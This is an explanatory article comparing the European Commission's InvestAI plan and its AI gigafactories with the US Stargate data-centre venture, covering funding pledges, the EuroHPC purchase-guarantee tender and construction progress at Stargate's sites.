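# InvestAI and the Stargate Project: Europe's and America's AI Computing Plans Compared

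## The two announcements of early 2025 and how they came to be compared

InvestAI is an initiative of the European Commission, the executive of the European Union, to mobilise €200 billion of public and private investment in artificial intelligence (AI). Stargate is a venture that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, formed with the Japanese investment group SoftBank and the US software company Oracle to spend $500 billion on AI data centres in the United States. Stargate was announced on 21 January 2025. The Commission launched InvestAI three weeks later, on 11 February, and several news outlets interpreted it as Europe's reply. "Mobilise" is the Commission's own word, and it means bringing about investment from all sources, most of it other people's money, rather than having the money and spending it.

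### Chips, megawatts and gigawatts

A large AI model is a mathematical system with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers by training the model, which means running huge quantities of text, images or other data through it and correcting it a little each time. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, takes further computation for each question. Most of this work is simple calculations that a machine can do at the same time. An ordinary computer processor handles varied tasks mostly one after another, while a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first made for video games, does thousands of calculations at once. Developers link thousands of GPUs into clusters.

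Demand for such clusters has grown fast. *Built for Purpose?*, a policy brief on the EU's computing plans (Hess and Sieker, 2025), estimates that the computation used to train leading models has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 became the first model to take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. The brief counts 36 such models by October 2025, including 28 from American laboratories and two from European ones, both trained by the French company Mistral.

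A count of chips is the simplest way to state the size of a data centre, but a newer chip can do the work of several older ones. Analysts therefore often convert to H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Builders also state size in megawatts (millions of watts) or gigawatts (thousands of megawatts), because a site's power supply limits how many chips of any make it can run. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a ranking by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these sites. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50 per cent to the power the computers need, and announcements do not always make clear whether their figures include this extra power. Epoch AI (2025) put the typical investment at $29 billion per gigawatt of total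 facility power.

### Stargate, 21 January 2025

President Donald Trump presented Stargate at the White House in his first week back in office, with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle beside him. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), a short statement also signed by SoftBank, describes a new company that "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years and would begin deploying $100 billion "immediately". The first equity would come from SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, with SoftBank's Masayoshi Son as chairman. The technology partners were the chip companies Nvidia and Arm, along with Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI. Construction had already started in Texas.

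OpenAI gave national reasons for the plan: American leadership in AI, hundreds of thousands of jobs, re-industrialisation and the security of the United States and its allies. But the only customer was OpenAI itself, and the statement's first sentence described the new infrastructure as "for OpenAI". Some readers evidently missed this, because it made news two days later when the Financial Times reported that Stargate would serve OpenAI exclusively. Shah (2025) relayed the story for Reuters in *Stargate artificial intelligence project to exclusively serve OpenAI, FT reports*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI emerges as sole customer for proposed Stargate AI infrastructure project*, the newspaper's sources also said that the venture would get no government money and had not yet secured its funding.

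The January statement also gives the plan's size only in dollars, with no chip count or power figure. Eight months later, in a joint release, SoftBank (2025), OpenAI and Oracle referred to the "$500 billion, 10-gigawatt commitment we announced in January", although the January text includes neither a gigawatt figure nor the word "commitment". By then they were also using "Stargate" for OpenAI's whole infrastructure platform.

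### InvestAI, 11 February 2025

The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, launched InvestAI at the AI Action Summit, an international meeting in Paris. According to *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (von der Leyen, 2025), a group of companies and investors called the EU AI Champions Initiative had pledged €150 billion, and the Commission would "top up" that sum by €50 billion. The part of this €200 billion that most resembles Stargate is a new €20 billion fund for four "AI gigafactories", each with around 100,000 chips of the latest generation. The official launch text, *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (European Commission, 2025), says these sites would train the largest AI models, for fields such as medicine and science. The planned number of sites changed later.

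Von der Leyen compared the project to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva where researchers from many countries share the world's largest particle accelerator. Public authorities would similarly ensure that computing power was available, researchers, entrepreneurs and investors would come to it, and industries would pool their data. Von der Leyen acknowledged in Paris that the comparison is limited, because a gigafactory needs private capital and private companies as full partners.

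The EU already had "AI factories", which are easy to confuse with gigafactories. An AI factory is a centre built around a public supercomputer, with data, training and support for start-ups and researchers. EuroHPC, a joint undertaking of the EU and participating states, runs the programme. In the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), published that April, the best-equipped factories have up to 25,000 advanced AI chips and a gigafactory has more than 100,000. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025), factories are suitable only for "middle-range" models, and anything larger needs a gigafactory.

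The legal definition followed in January 2026 and does not specify a number of chips. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026), a gigafactory is a large facility able to handle the "complete lifecycle" of very large models, from development to inference at scale. According to the preamble, this requires at least three to four times as many chips as the most powerful AI factories have. Hess and Sieker count a gigafactory as 100,000 H100-equivalents, which is less computing power than 100,000 of the newest chips, since each of those is worth more than one H100.

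### How InvestAI became Europe's Stargate

The Commission was slow to compare its own plans with Stargate. When reporters asked about Stargate on 22 January, it noted the "extensive cooperation" that already existed with the United States and said it wanted to pursue its own initiatives, according to Stieffatre's *EU struggles to compete with Donald Trump's massive AI project Stargate*, written for the news service Agence Europe. Stieffatre put Stargate at almost 200 times the size of the EU's AI factories initiative. The ratio falls to about 48 if one uses the Commission's own figure of €10 billion for the factories, which also covers supercomputers and runs from 2021 to 2027.

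*Stargate and the fight for AI supremacy*, published by the Brussels think tank CEPS on 27 January 2025, called the American plan a "wake-up call" and existing European efforts "a drop in the ocean". It proposed a coordinated "moonshot" under von der Leyen, funded by EU and national money, private capital and philanthropy, along with reforms to steer pension savings into technology. CEPS wanted public money to go into big bets rather than many small efforts. It noted that technology leaders were already arguing over whether Stargate's funds existed, but judged the political backing to be real.

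InvestAI was announced within weeks of Stargate. Stargate may well have affected the size of InvestAI's headline figure or the urgency of its launch, but the idea of large shared computing sites predates Stargate. The gigafactories first appeared in the Competitiveness Compass, an economic strategy that the Commission adopted on 29 January, only eight days after Stargate was announced, and such strategies usually take months to write. The smaller AI factories go back to January 2024. Jörg Bienert, the head of the German AI Association, had called for a "CERN for AI" in 2021, according to the AI news site The Decoder.

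The politician who did name Stargate was the French president, Emmanuel Macron. On the Sunday before the InvestAI launch, he announced €109 billion of investment in AI projects in France, separate from InvestAI, and called it "the equivalent for France" of Stargate. Kroet (2025), in *EU to mobilise €200 billion for AI investment*, reported that remark, the InvestAI launch and Stargate's figures in a single article, which may explain why readers confused them. The French package also shared an investor with Stargate, MGX, which was to provide the first money for a data centre campus in France. The United Arab Emirates had promised to fund the campus with €30 billion to €50 billion.

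Neither the Commission's launch text nor von der Leyen's launch speech contains the word "Stargate". She came closest to mentioning it shortly before the launch, at a working meeting with European leaders and company heads. "Similar projects have also been announced in the US, by leading AI players," she said in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the European working meeting*, before promising that in Europe computing power would not be "a monopoly of a few". At the launch, she rejected the idea that Europe should "replicate what others are doing". The Commission claimed the largest public investment in AI and the largest public-private partnership for trustworthy AI, but Stargate was not competing in either category.

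The press compared the two plans openly. "Europe has its own 'Stargate' program," wrote TechSpot. Latitude Media's *Europe responds to Stargate* (2025) said that InvestAI "echoes Stargate's structure". This overstates the similarity, since Stargate was a company with four named shareholders and InvestAI consisted of pledges and a fund still to be set up. A month later, a Reuters analysis republished in Gulf Today as *The issues facing Europe's AI gigafactories* (2025) used the phrase "answer to" Stargate. On the same day, TechCentral.ie's *Europe invests €20bn in AI megafactories* (2025) attributed the description of InvestAI as a response to Stargate to von der Leyen herself, but the text of her Paris speech does not support this.

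Europeans also had other concerns besides Stargate. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that seemed to need far less computing power than its American rivals. This suggested that a latecomer could catch up, but it also made giant data centres look like a doubtful investment. The outgoing Biden administration had drawn up limits on AI chip exports that exempted only ten of the EU's 27 member states. In Paris the US vice-president, JD Vance, speaking immediately before von der Leyen, warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry, according to the AFP report in Fortune's *EU to mobilize $206 billion in AI investment* (2025).

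### Early doubts and the case for shared access

Sceptics first questioned InvestAI's size. The Decoder pointed out that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta were investing nearly $320 billion in AI in 2025 alone, more than InvestAI hoped to raise in total. Gulf Today compared the gigafactories with a single Meta project in Louisiana, for which it gave figures of 1.5 gigawatts of power, 1.3 million GPUs and a price of $10 billion. Those figures are inconsistent, because 1.3 million GPUs would cost $52 billion at the $40,000 per chip that Gulf Today gives. At the same price, the chips for one gigafactory would cost about $4 billion, excluding buildings and power lines.

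At least part of the new fund would be money transferred from other uses. The Commission's initial contribution would come from existing programmes, chiefly Digital Europe, Horizon Europe and InvestEU, and member states could add some of their cohesion funds, the EU's money for regional development. Communications of the ACM's *Can EU's €200B 'InvestAI' Initiative Close Europe's AI Gap* reports that EU officials declined repeated requests for an interview about progress in finding contributors for the rest of the fund.

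Bertin Martens of the Brussels think tank Bruegel had a more basic worry, which was what Europe would do with a model trained at such a site. Europe has no cloud business like Amazon's and no company with OpenAI's millions of paying users. Hess and Sieker later reached a similar view from the data. Only leading AI laboratories generate the workloads that gigafactories are meant for, and by their count Europe has just one, Mistral. This objection seems stronger than the one about size, because more money would not solve the problem.

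The Commission replied, in effect, that it was building for a different kind of user. At the launch, it wrote that "every company, not only the biggest players" should have access to large-scale computing, and von der Leyen wanted developers to compete on ideas rather than on the "size of their financial firepower". According to *Europe's AI U-turn raises doubts, hopes* (Struta, 2025), Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that start-ups would use the EU's AI infrastructure free of charge for "innovation purposes", while commercial users would pay for what they used. Mistral's history partly supports the Commission's argument. The company built an early model, Mistral 7B, on Leonardo, an EU supercomputer in Italy, but then complained that Europe had too little computing power and, by mid-2025, was reportedly building its own computing capacity.

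### Two totals that measure different things

Stargate's headline figure of $500 billion, then worth about €480 billion, is about 2.4 times InvestAI's €200 billion. But the €200 billion is for AI investment in general. It includes €150 billion that the Champions pledged over five years, which could go to energy grids, cloud computing and semiconductor supply chains as well as data centres. The Commission set aside €20 billion for very large computing sites, and Stargate is 24 times as large as that. This second ratio is closer to a like-for-like comparison, though it leaves out whatever the Champions might spend on data centres, which nobody had specified.

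The intended users also differed. All of Stargate's $500 billion was for data centres to serve OpenAI, and other firms would benefit mainly by buying OpenAI's products. A gigafactory was to rent or lend its chips to outsiders, so that a small European company could train its own model there.

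## Where the money comes from on each side

Most of the large figures in both plans are aims rather than commitments, which a budget or signed contract obliges someone to fund. A government that mobilises €200 billion may spend only a small part of it, and Stargate's founders wrote only that the new company "intends to invest" $500 billion. European figures are especially hard to classify. Warso and Keserű found in *From frameworks to factories* that headline totals often mix political targets, private pledges and binding commitments, and that the EU has no consistent way of labelling its spending on AI.

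### What stood behind the €200 billion

The EU AI Champions Initiative accounts for €150 billion, or three-quarters, of InvestAI's total. More than 60 European companies, including Airbus, Volkswagen and Mistral, launched the initiative, but the money was to come from more than 20 investment firms. These include Blackstone and KKR of the United States and EQT of Sweden, according to Nordic Life Science's *60+ European companies launch the ‘EU AI Champions Initiative’*. The firms "stand ready" to spend the sum over five years if Europe creates a suitable framework for AI with viable investment opportunities.

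This is a weak promise. The condition is so vague that any investor could say Europe had not met it. The total also includes "previously raised funds", so it counts money that firms already had and might have spent in Europe anyway. When Communications of the ACM asked for details, a spokeswoman for the Champions only repeated that the investors stood ready to "activate" €150 billion.

In *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race* (Open Future, 2026), Zuzanna Warso suggests that much of the pledged money may have been planned already. Venture capital firms put about $17.5 billion into Europe's AI companies in 2025, up from a little over $10 billion in 2024. Spread evenly, the pledge is €30 billion a year. That is more than the venture capital total, but firms like Blackstone also buy established companies and buildings, which venture capital figures don't cover. Warso cites an OECD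 estimate that all AI investment in the EU, public and private, was about €257 billion in 2023. A year's share of the pledge is about 12 per cent of that, so the firms might meet the pledge without changing their plans.

The other €50 billion was the EU's "top up". Von der Leyen gave that figure in Paris, but it does not appear in the Commission's launch text, which specifies only the €20 billion for gigafactories. The Commission must fund new priorities from within a seven-year budget, the multiannual financial framework, which currently runs from 2021 to 2027. Warso concludes that the Commission assembled the €50 billion from programmes that EU lawmakers had approved long before, probably with contributions from member states.

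The European Commission also planned a "layered" fund, with shares of different risk and return, in which the EU budget would reduce the risk for other investors. The public investor in such a fund usually takes the first losses, which makes the remaining shares safer and easier to sell, so a small public sum can attract a much larger private one. By 2026, however, the gigafactory plan relied mainly on a promise to buy computing time.

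### From €20 billion to €30 billion

In July 2026 EuroHPC invited bids for up to seven gigafactories, instead of the four that von der Leyen had announced. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, put the public money at up to €10 billion and the private investment it should attract at €20 billion. The total of up to €30 billion suggests that the plan has grown by half since 2025, when the total was €20 billion.

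The public part may have shrunk. Hess and Sieker, in their brief for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, understood the original €20 billion fund as covering about a third of each site's capital costs, which would imply a total of about €60 billion. A third of the capital costs in the 2026 plan is €10 billion. This is not clearly a cut in public money, because private investors could also have held shares in the original fund. The European Commission now describes the €20 billion as a sum to "be mobilised", with financing from the EU, the European Investment Bank (the EU's public lender) and national budgets helping to draw in private money.

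Half of the €10 billion would come from the EU, and most of that half depends on a budget that did not yet exist when the tender opened. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) ("JU" stands for joint undertaking) divide the EU money as follows:

| | Each of 4 medium-sized sites | Each of 3 large sites | All 7 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, current EU budget | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
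| Expansion, next EU budget | up to €400 million | up to €800 million | up to €4 billion |

Only the funding in the first row is firm. The funding in the second depends on EU governments and the European Parliament agreeing a budget for 2028 to 2034, and on the EU setting up a successor to EuroHPC and approving the spending each year. The €1 billion is 2 per cent of the €50 billion that von der Leyen announced. It is set aside but not owed until EuroHPC signs contracts with the winners, whom it expected to select in early 2027.

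Member states have to at least match the EU's contribution. The law required them to commit their funds before the tender opened, but some were evidently late. In November 2026 EuroHPC moved the deadline for medium-sized sites to February 2027 because, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), governments needed time to complete their budget procedures and "submit financial commitments". The commitments are also conditional, and a country keeps its money if EuroHPC selects no site there, according to a question-and-answer document that EuroHPC JU issued before the tender.

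Governments may fund the national half from their shares of the EU's pandemic recovery fund or cohesion funds instead of from national taxes, so EU money can in effect match other EU money.

### How the purchase guarantee works

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the law that defined gigafactories, offered two ways to support them. The EU could pay a capital grant of up to 17 per cent of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure, which includes chips, storage, networks and dedicated cooling but not the data centre building. Or it could commit in advance to buying computing time worth up to the same amount. A grant would make EuroHPC part-owner of the machines for at least five years, while a purchase would give it only time on them. EuroHPC first planned to let bidders choose, but in the tender it settled on purchases.

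A gigafactory would then go ahead in this order:

1. A group of companies and investors, called a consortium, wins the tender and signs a framework contract and a first purchase contract.
2. The consortium raises the money, buys the chips and gets the site ready, within 18 months of signing.
3. EuroHPC accepts a technical audit, and the site starts operating.
4. The EU and the participating states begin regular payments, which continue for five years, and receive computing time in return.
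5. If the next EU budget provides the money, the public buyers sign further contracts and the consortium has up to 12 months to expand the site.

Suppose that a large site's computing infrastructure costs €4 billion over both phases. The EU may buy at most 17 per cent of that, or €680 million of computing time. Member states must at least match whatever the EU buys, which at the maximum means another €680 million. Together they would pay €1.36 billion, or about €272 million a year for five years. Only €200 million of the EU's share is firm, and the other €480 million waits on the next budget. (A medium-sized site could not receive €680 million from the EU at all, because its ceiling is €500 million.)

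The consortium needs the whole €4 billion, plus money for the building, before the payments for the public purchases arrive, and it pays all the running costs. Other customers must cover the €2.64 billion that the public purchases do not, plus the building and running costs. Because the EU pays its part in five yearly payments of €136 million, the €680 million total is worth about €543 million on the day the site opens, at an interest rate of 8 per cent.

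The figures of €10 billion public and €20 billion private therefore show how the cost is meant to be split in the end, but private partners finance nearly everything at the start. The guarantee gives them an income that they can show to a bank. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that bidders must also provide evidence of demand for the remaining capacity, such as letters of intent or signed contracts, and that this demand may come from large foreign cloud companies.

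The EU could also end up spending less than €5 billion. A large site would reach its €1 billion ceiling only if its computing infrastructure alone cost about €5.9 billion, but EuroHPC estimates that an entire gigafactory would cost "at least" €4 billion to €5 billion.

### Who owes what to whom in Stargate

Stargate has no public budget, so its commitments are in contracts between companies. Equity is money that owners put in for a share of the business, and they are the last to get it back if the business fails. Debt has to be repaid with interest however the business does. A lease obliges a tenant to pay rent for a fixed number of years, and a customer contract obliges the customer to pay for computing as the supplier delivers it. Lenders care a great deal about leases and customer contracts because the rent and customer payments repay the debt.

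Stargate's first site is in Abilene, Texas. The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl had put in about $5 billion, and that the bank JPMorgan had lent the site's owners $9.6 billion. Oracle was to lease the site from the owners for 15 years and fill it with about $40 billion of Nvidia chips, and OpenAI would rent the computing power from Oracle. SoftBank, which was responsible for Stargate's finances, had no role in this arrangement.

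SoftBank's finances had been in dispute from the first day. Elon Musk wrote on X that the partners "don't actually have the money" and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that this was wrong and invited Musk to visit the first site, which was already under construction. Musk was hardly neutral, since he ran a rival AI company and was suing OpenAI. But Altman's answer did not settle the matter, because a building site in Texas was evidence of funding for only the first few billion of the $500 billion.

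No company had $500 billion in hand, and the plan did not require it, because developers normally borrow for large data centres as they build. The plan depended on whether the partners could keep raising money. SoftBank raised a good deal. It agreed in March 2025 to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, sold its entire holding in Nvidia for $5.8 billion that autumn, and finished paying OpenAI in December. But OpenAI could spend the investment on Stargate or on other things.

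The largest known obligation is OpenAI's contract with Oracle, which the partners valued at more than $300 billion over five years in their joint release of September 2025. That averages more than $60 billion a year, while OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion. The contract counts as a commitment because OpenAI has signed it, but OpenAI can only honour it by growing very fast or raising more money from investors.

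Oracle has made long commitments of its own based on such contracts. In its quarterly filing for the period to November 2025, it disclosed $248 billion of future lease commitments, nearly all for data centres and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years. Not all of this is for OpenAI, but the leases run at least three times as long as OpenAI's five-year, $300 billion contract. In February 2026 Oracle said it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year, through debt and new shares, to build capacity that OpenAI and other customers had ordered.

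OpenAI's larger totals were much less firm. In November 2025 Altman spoke of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, across all of the company's suppliers. Three months later OpenAI told investors it expected to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, so the real reduction is smaller than it looks. But OpenAI could not have reduced signed obligations just by changing its forecast, which suggests that much of the $1.4 trillion was planned spending rather than signed contracts.

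Investors' doubts returned in November 2026, when AI shares fell sharply. Oracle responded that its OpenAI contract was fully funded. This assurance was stronger than any the partners gave in January 2025, but Oracle had an obvious interest in calming its shareholders. Besides money to build the data centres, Oracle also needs a customer that can keep paying after they open.

### How public and how private the plans are

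Private money makes up 75 per cent of InvestAI's headline total, and private investors are to supply about two-thirds of the money for the gigafactories, so InvestAI and Stargate can't be classed simply as a public plan and a private one. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) calls the public buyers an "anchor customer", meaning a large early customer whose orders help a project to borrow. The private share could be somewhat smaller than advertised if the European Investment Bank lends to the consortia.

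Public bodies have more control over Europe's plan than over Stargate. EuroHPC selects the sites, and each gigafactory must have a governance body of officials from the Commission and the states that fund it. That body can block a change of ownership, a major financial restructuring or access by foreign users that raises security concerns. The US government has no comparable role in Stargate.

Washington has helped Stargate mostly in ways other than direct funding. Donald Trump hosted its launch at the White House and promised emergency declarations to help it get electricity. In July 2025 he ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres. A tax law passed that month lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment such as chips in the year they buy it, which postpones tax. Texas also exempts large data centres from sales tax on much of their equipment. The permitting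 and tax measures are open to Stargate's competitors too, and the tax breaks are worth a lot to any company spending billions on chips.

In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to extend a 35 per cent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. A few days later its finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke of a federal "backstop" for the industry's borrowing, which would have left taxpayers to cover lenders' losses. Friar soon withdrew the remark, and Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. One of Stargate's four founding shareholders, MGX, does have government backing, through the state-linked investors who set it up in Abu Dhabi.

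### Who loses if demand disappoints

If too few people want a gigafactory's computing time, the public buyers would lose no more than they had agreed to pay for it. In the first phase, that would be €1 billion for the EU and at least as much for the member states, over five years. The consortium and its lenders would bear the rest of the loss. They would have little time to recover it, because EuroHPC assumes that such chips typically lose their value over five years. The original machines will therefore be close to worthless when the public payments stop, and by then the consortium must have earned the other two-thirds of their cost from customers it still has to find.

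Stargate's builders have a customer for their capacity, OpenAI, but they depend on it almost completely. If OpenAI could not pay, its shareholders, including SoftBank, would lose money first. Oracle would lose the income while still owing rent on the buildings and interest on its debt. If Oracle then failed to pay, the site owners and their banks would lose money too. American taxpayers have guaranteed none of this, although many own Oracle shares through their pension funds. Oracle could offer the space to other AI companies, but if OpenAI had failed for lack of demand, those companies would probably have idle chips too.

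## How much computing power each side has ordered, begun and switched on

A data centre goes through four stages: announced, contracted, under construction and operating. It is contracted when a signed agreement obliges one party to supply the capacity or another to pay for it, under construction when builders start work on the site, and operating when its chips are running for a user. Plans can shrink or move at any point before the last stage, so planned gigawatts are a poor measure of how much computing power is available.

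In early December 2026 the two plans stood far apart. The power figures below include cooling.

| Stage | Stargate's US sites | EU gigafactories |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | over 9 GW at seven sites, plus a 10 GW campus in Ohio | up to seven sites |
| Contracted | over 10 GW by April 2026, then the Ohio campus in August | none |
| Under construction | about 8 GW at five large sites | no site selected |
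| Operating | 0.9 GW confirmed, 1.2 GW estimated, all at Abilene | none |

### Stargate's contracts

Six months after its White House launch, the Stargate joint venture had reportedly signed no contracts, according to heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Oracle agreed on another 4.5 gigawatts, and in September the partners named five new sites. According to Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture*, three came under the Oracle agreement: Shackelford County, Texas; Doña Ana County, New Mexico; and a Midwest site later identified as Port Washington, Wisconsin. SoftBank was the partner for the other two, in Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio. The developer Vantage had already announced the Shackelford campus in August as a $25 billion project of its own.

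Data Center Frontier's *Scaling Stargate* put the planned total at nearly 7 gigawatts and more than $400 billion. Another site in Saline Township, Michigan, raised it to over 8 gigawatts and $450 billion that autumn, according to TechInformed.

On 29 April 2026, OpenAI declared that it had met its 10-gigawatt goal. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the goal as "securing" 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029, and says that the company had added more than 3 gigawatts in the previous 90 days. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) reports that the 10 gigawatts consisted of signed contracts. Only about 3 per cent of that amount was running at Stargate's US sites at the time. OpenAI did not list the contracts or say whether its gigawatts include cooling, so outsiders cannot easily check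 the total.

### What Epoch AI could see from above

The best independent evidence on the later stages comes from Epoch AI. Its *Methodology* describes how analysts find sites through news reports and company announcements, then study satellite images, permits and company disclosures. They use this evidence to model each site's power, computing capacity and cost. Cooling equipment is a useful clue because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the chillers that remove it stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph them.

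Epoch AI's survey *OpenAI Stargate* (April 2026) found activity at all seven US sites. Their planned capacity totaled over 9 gigawatts, close to New York City's peak demand. Only Abilene was operating, at 0.3 gigawatts.

Epoch AI had first estimated Abilene's operational capacity at 0.6 gigawatts, because four of its eight buildings appeared to be in use. Days later, Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational there. Epoch AI took this to mean IT power, the power for the computers alone, and estimated that cooling and other equipment brought the total to about 0.3 gigawatts, consistent with two buildings in use. The other two of the four looked finished from the outside, but satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside are working.

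On 10 September Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings to its customer, with 618 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two were running by 1 November, which would bring the site to 824 megawatts of IT power, or about 1.2 gigawatts with cooling. It infers this from how long an earlier building took, and Oracle gave no date for the last two.

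Epoch AI ranks Abilene second among the world's AI data centres by computing power and third by IT power, after SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis and the campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for Anthropic.

Epoch AI's directory also has pages on *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, *OpenAI Stargate Milam*, *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* and *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin*. None of these five sites had computing power online when Epoch AI last updated their pages, between May and July 2026.

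| Site | Planned IT power | Planned H100-equivalents | Latest satellite evidence | Estimated completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 1.0 million | all buildings roofed, July | November 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 1,400 MW | 3.6 million | steel frames for three of ten buildings, April | November 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 5.1 million | structural work, no finished roofs, June | end of 2028 |
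| Milam County, Texas | 857 MW | 2.5 million | roofing on the first building, March | end of 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 902 MW | 2.6 million | two buildings half roofed, July | end of 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 988 MW | 2.9 million | groundwork for the first building, March | end of 2028 |

These six sites add up to 6.7 gigawatts of IT power and nearly 18 million H100-equivalents. Lordstown, the seventh, is mainly a factory for servers and data centre equipment. Its data centre will probably stay below 0.3 gigawatts, and in April Epoch AI saw cleared land but no large-scale data centre construction.

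Most of the completion dates are cautious guesses. For Shackelford, Epoch AI takes the dates in state building filings and adds six months for installing and testing equipment. Vantage had promised to hand the first building over to the tenant in late 2026, but Epoch AI does not expect it to operate before August 2027. If these dates hold, Stargate will add little capacity at its US sites until the second half of 2027, and most of the new capacity will arrive in 2028.

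### Delays, costs and a much larger lease

OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, but in March 2026 it dropped the expansion and decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took over the adjacent 900-megawatt project. The decision did not affect the chips at the original eight buildings, but it shows that OpenAI can change its plans for a site even after construction has begun next door.

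The most detailed criticism comes from *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, a report by Cleanview, a company that tracks energy and data centre projects. A grid connection can take as long as seven years in parts of the United States, so Stargate's developers chose to build 6.8 gigawatts of their own power plants. Cleanview grants that this worked at first. The developer Crusoe finished the first two Abilene buildings in 12 months, faster than any others Cleanview has measured. But faults in power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time in its first winter, The Information reported. The third and fourth buildings, due in March 2026, were still not online in June.

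Epoch AI's directory lists those two buildings as operating from 23 May. If Cleanview is right, Epoch AI's estimates for them were too early twice, and those for the final two could be too early as well.

Amazon's New Carlisle campus passed one gigawatt in March 2026 using grid power, when Abilene had about a fifth as much. Cleanview also reports that Crusoe's data centres cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt including their gas plants, compared with the usual $9 billion to $11 billion for a building without chips. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Crusoe, because the operator of a site on the grid also pays for power stations through its electricity bills. The delays are harder to excuse. In New Mexico, the state's land office blocked a gas pipeline to the Stargate site in March.

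OpenAI responds that it signed up for computing power before its rivals did. Its operations chief, Denise Dresser, told staff in a memo that this gave the company "a real structural advantage" over Anthropic. In its April statement, OpenAI also pointed out that it had already trained its GPT-5.5 model at Abilene. Both points are fair, though the advantage Dresser described depends on the contracted sites opening on time. Oracle had delivered six buildings at Abilene by September, which weakens the case against that site itself.

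In August 2026 OpenAI leased a campus for 20 years from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, on the grounds of a former uranium processing plant in Ohio. The plan includes at least 10 gigawatts of new energy infrastructure, more than all seven earlier sites need together. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reports that the first 800 megawatts should start in 2028 and that construction will run to 2032, so most of the capacity won't exist until the 2030s. Nvidia is guaranteeing the first 4.25 gigawatts and has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses, up to $105 billion, if OpenAI leaves and no other tenant can be found. This makes the lease unusually secure for SB Energy.

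Local politics could slow these projects. Lordstown has banned future data centres, and residents are fighting the Michigan site. On 3 November voters across the United States approved dozens of measures to limit AI infrastructure. Two days later OpenAI promised to pay for the electricity and grid upgrades its sites need and to publish construction plans in advance, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*.

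### What now counts as Stargate

All these totals depend on what counts as Stargate. In 2025 OpenAI was already using the name for more than the original company. By April 2026 it was defining Stargate as its own "long-term effort" to build computing capacity, and Bloomberg Law called the name a catchall brand for all of OpenAI's data centre plans.

The wider meaning of "Stargate" makes the project look larger and faster. Work at Abilene began in May 2024, eight months before Stargate was announced, and Oracle owns the chips there. SoftBank was to own the hardware only at Milam County and Lordstown. If only those two sites counted, because SoftBank was supposed to lead the venture, Stargate would have nothing operating. OpenAI's much broader definition includes its plans abroad, such as those for Narvik in Norway and for Britain, and any contract it signs with any supplier.

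The Ohio campus fits either meaning. SoftBank's subsidiary will own it and OpenAI will use it, an arrangement closer to the original partnership than Abilene's. The seven US sites are the safest basis for a comparison with Europe, because Epoch AI has examined each of them and the list does not grow whenever OpenAI signs another contract.

### The gigafactories from four sites to seven

Between its first plan for four gigafactories and the tender for up to seven, the Commission was mostly occupied with consultation and lawmaking.

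In 2025 the European Commission asked companies whether they would be interested in building an AI gigafactory, and 76 respondents said yes. According to the Commission, they expected to buy at least three million of the latest processors in total. That is over seven times as many as Abilene holds. But the expressions of interest were not binding, and the Commission kept the respondents' names confidential, so it is unclear how many had money or land.

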